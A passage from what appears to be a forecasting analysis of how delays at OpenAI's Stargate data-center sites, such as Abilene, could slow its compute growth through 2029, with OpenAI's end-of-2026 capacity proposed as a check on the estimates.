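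Current progress is a weak test, however, because the effects of a compute shortage take time to appear. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. On that estimate, a shortage in 2028 might not be obvious in new models until 2030 or later.

The argument that the gap has only a minor effect is convincing for 2027, when the seven sites would supply a small share of OpenAI's computing even if they opened on time. It is weaker for 2028 and 2029, when OpenAI's plan relies on them more and its growth is due to slow. Forecasters who assume Stargate's announced dates could reasonably subtract less than a month of compute growth at the end of 2027 and five to nine months at the end of 2028. Forecasts based on capacity that is already running need no adjustment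 unless delays are getting longer across the industry.

OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2026 would be the best check on these estimates. A total of 5 to 6 GW would mean that OpenAI had roughly kept up its past growth despite Abilene's delay, and that other suppliers had provided most of the increase. A total closer to 4 GW would mean that its capacity had only about doubled in a year. Abilene's delay involves at most a few hundred megawatts, so most of that shortfall would have to come from suppliers outside Stargate.
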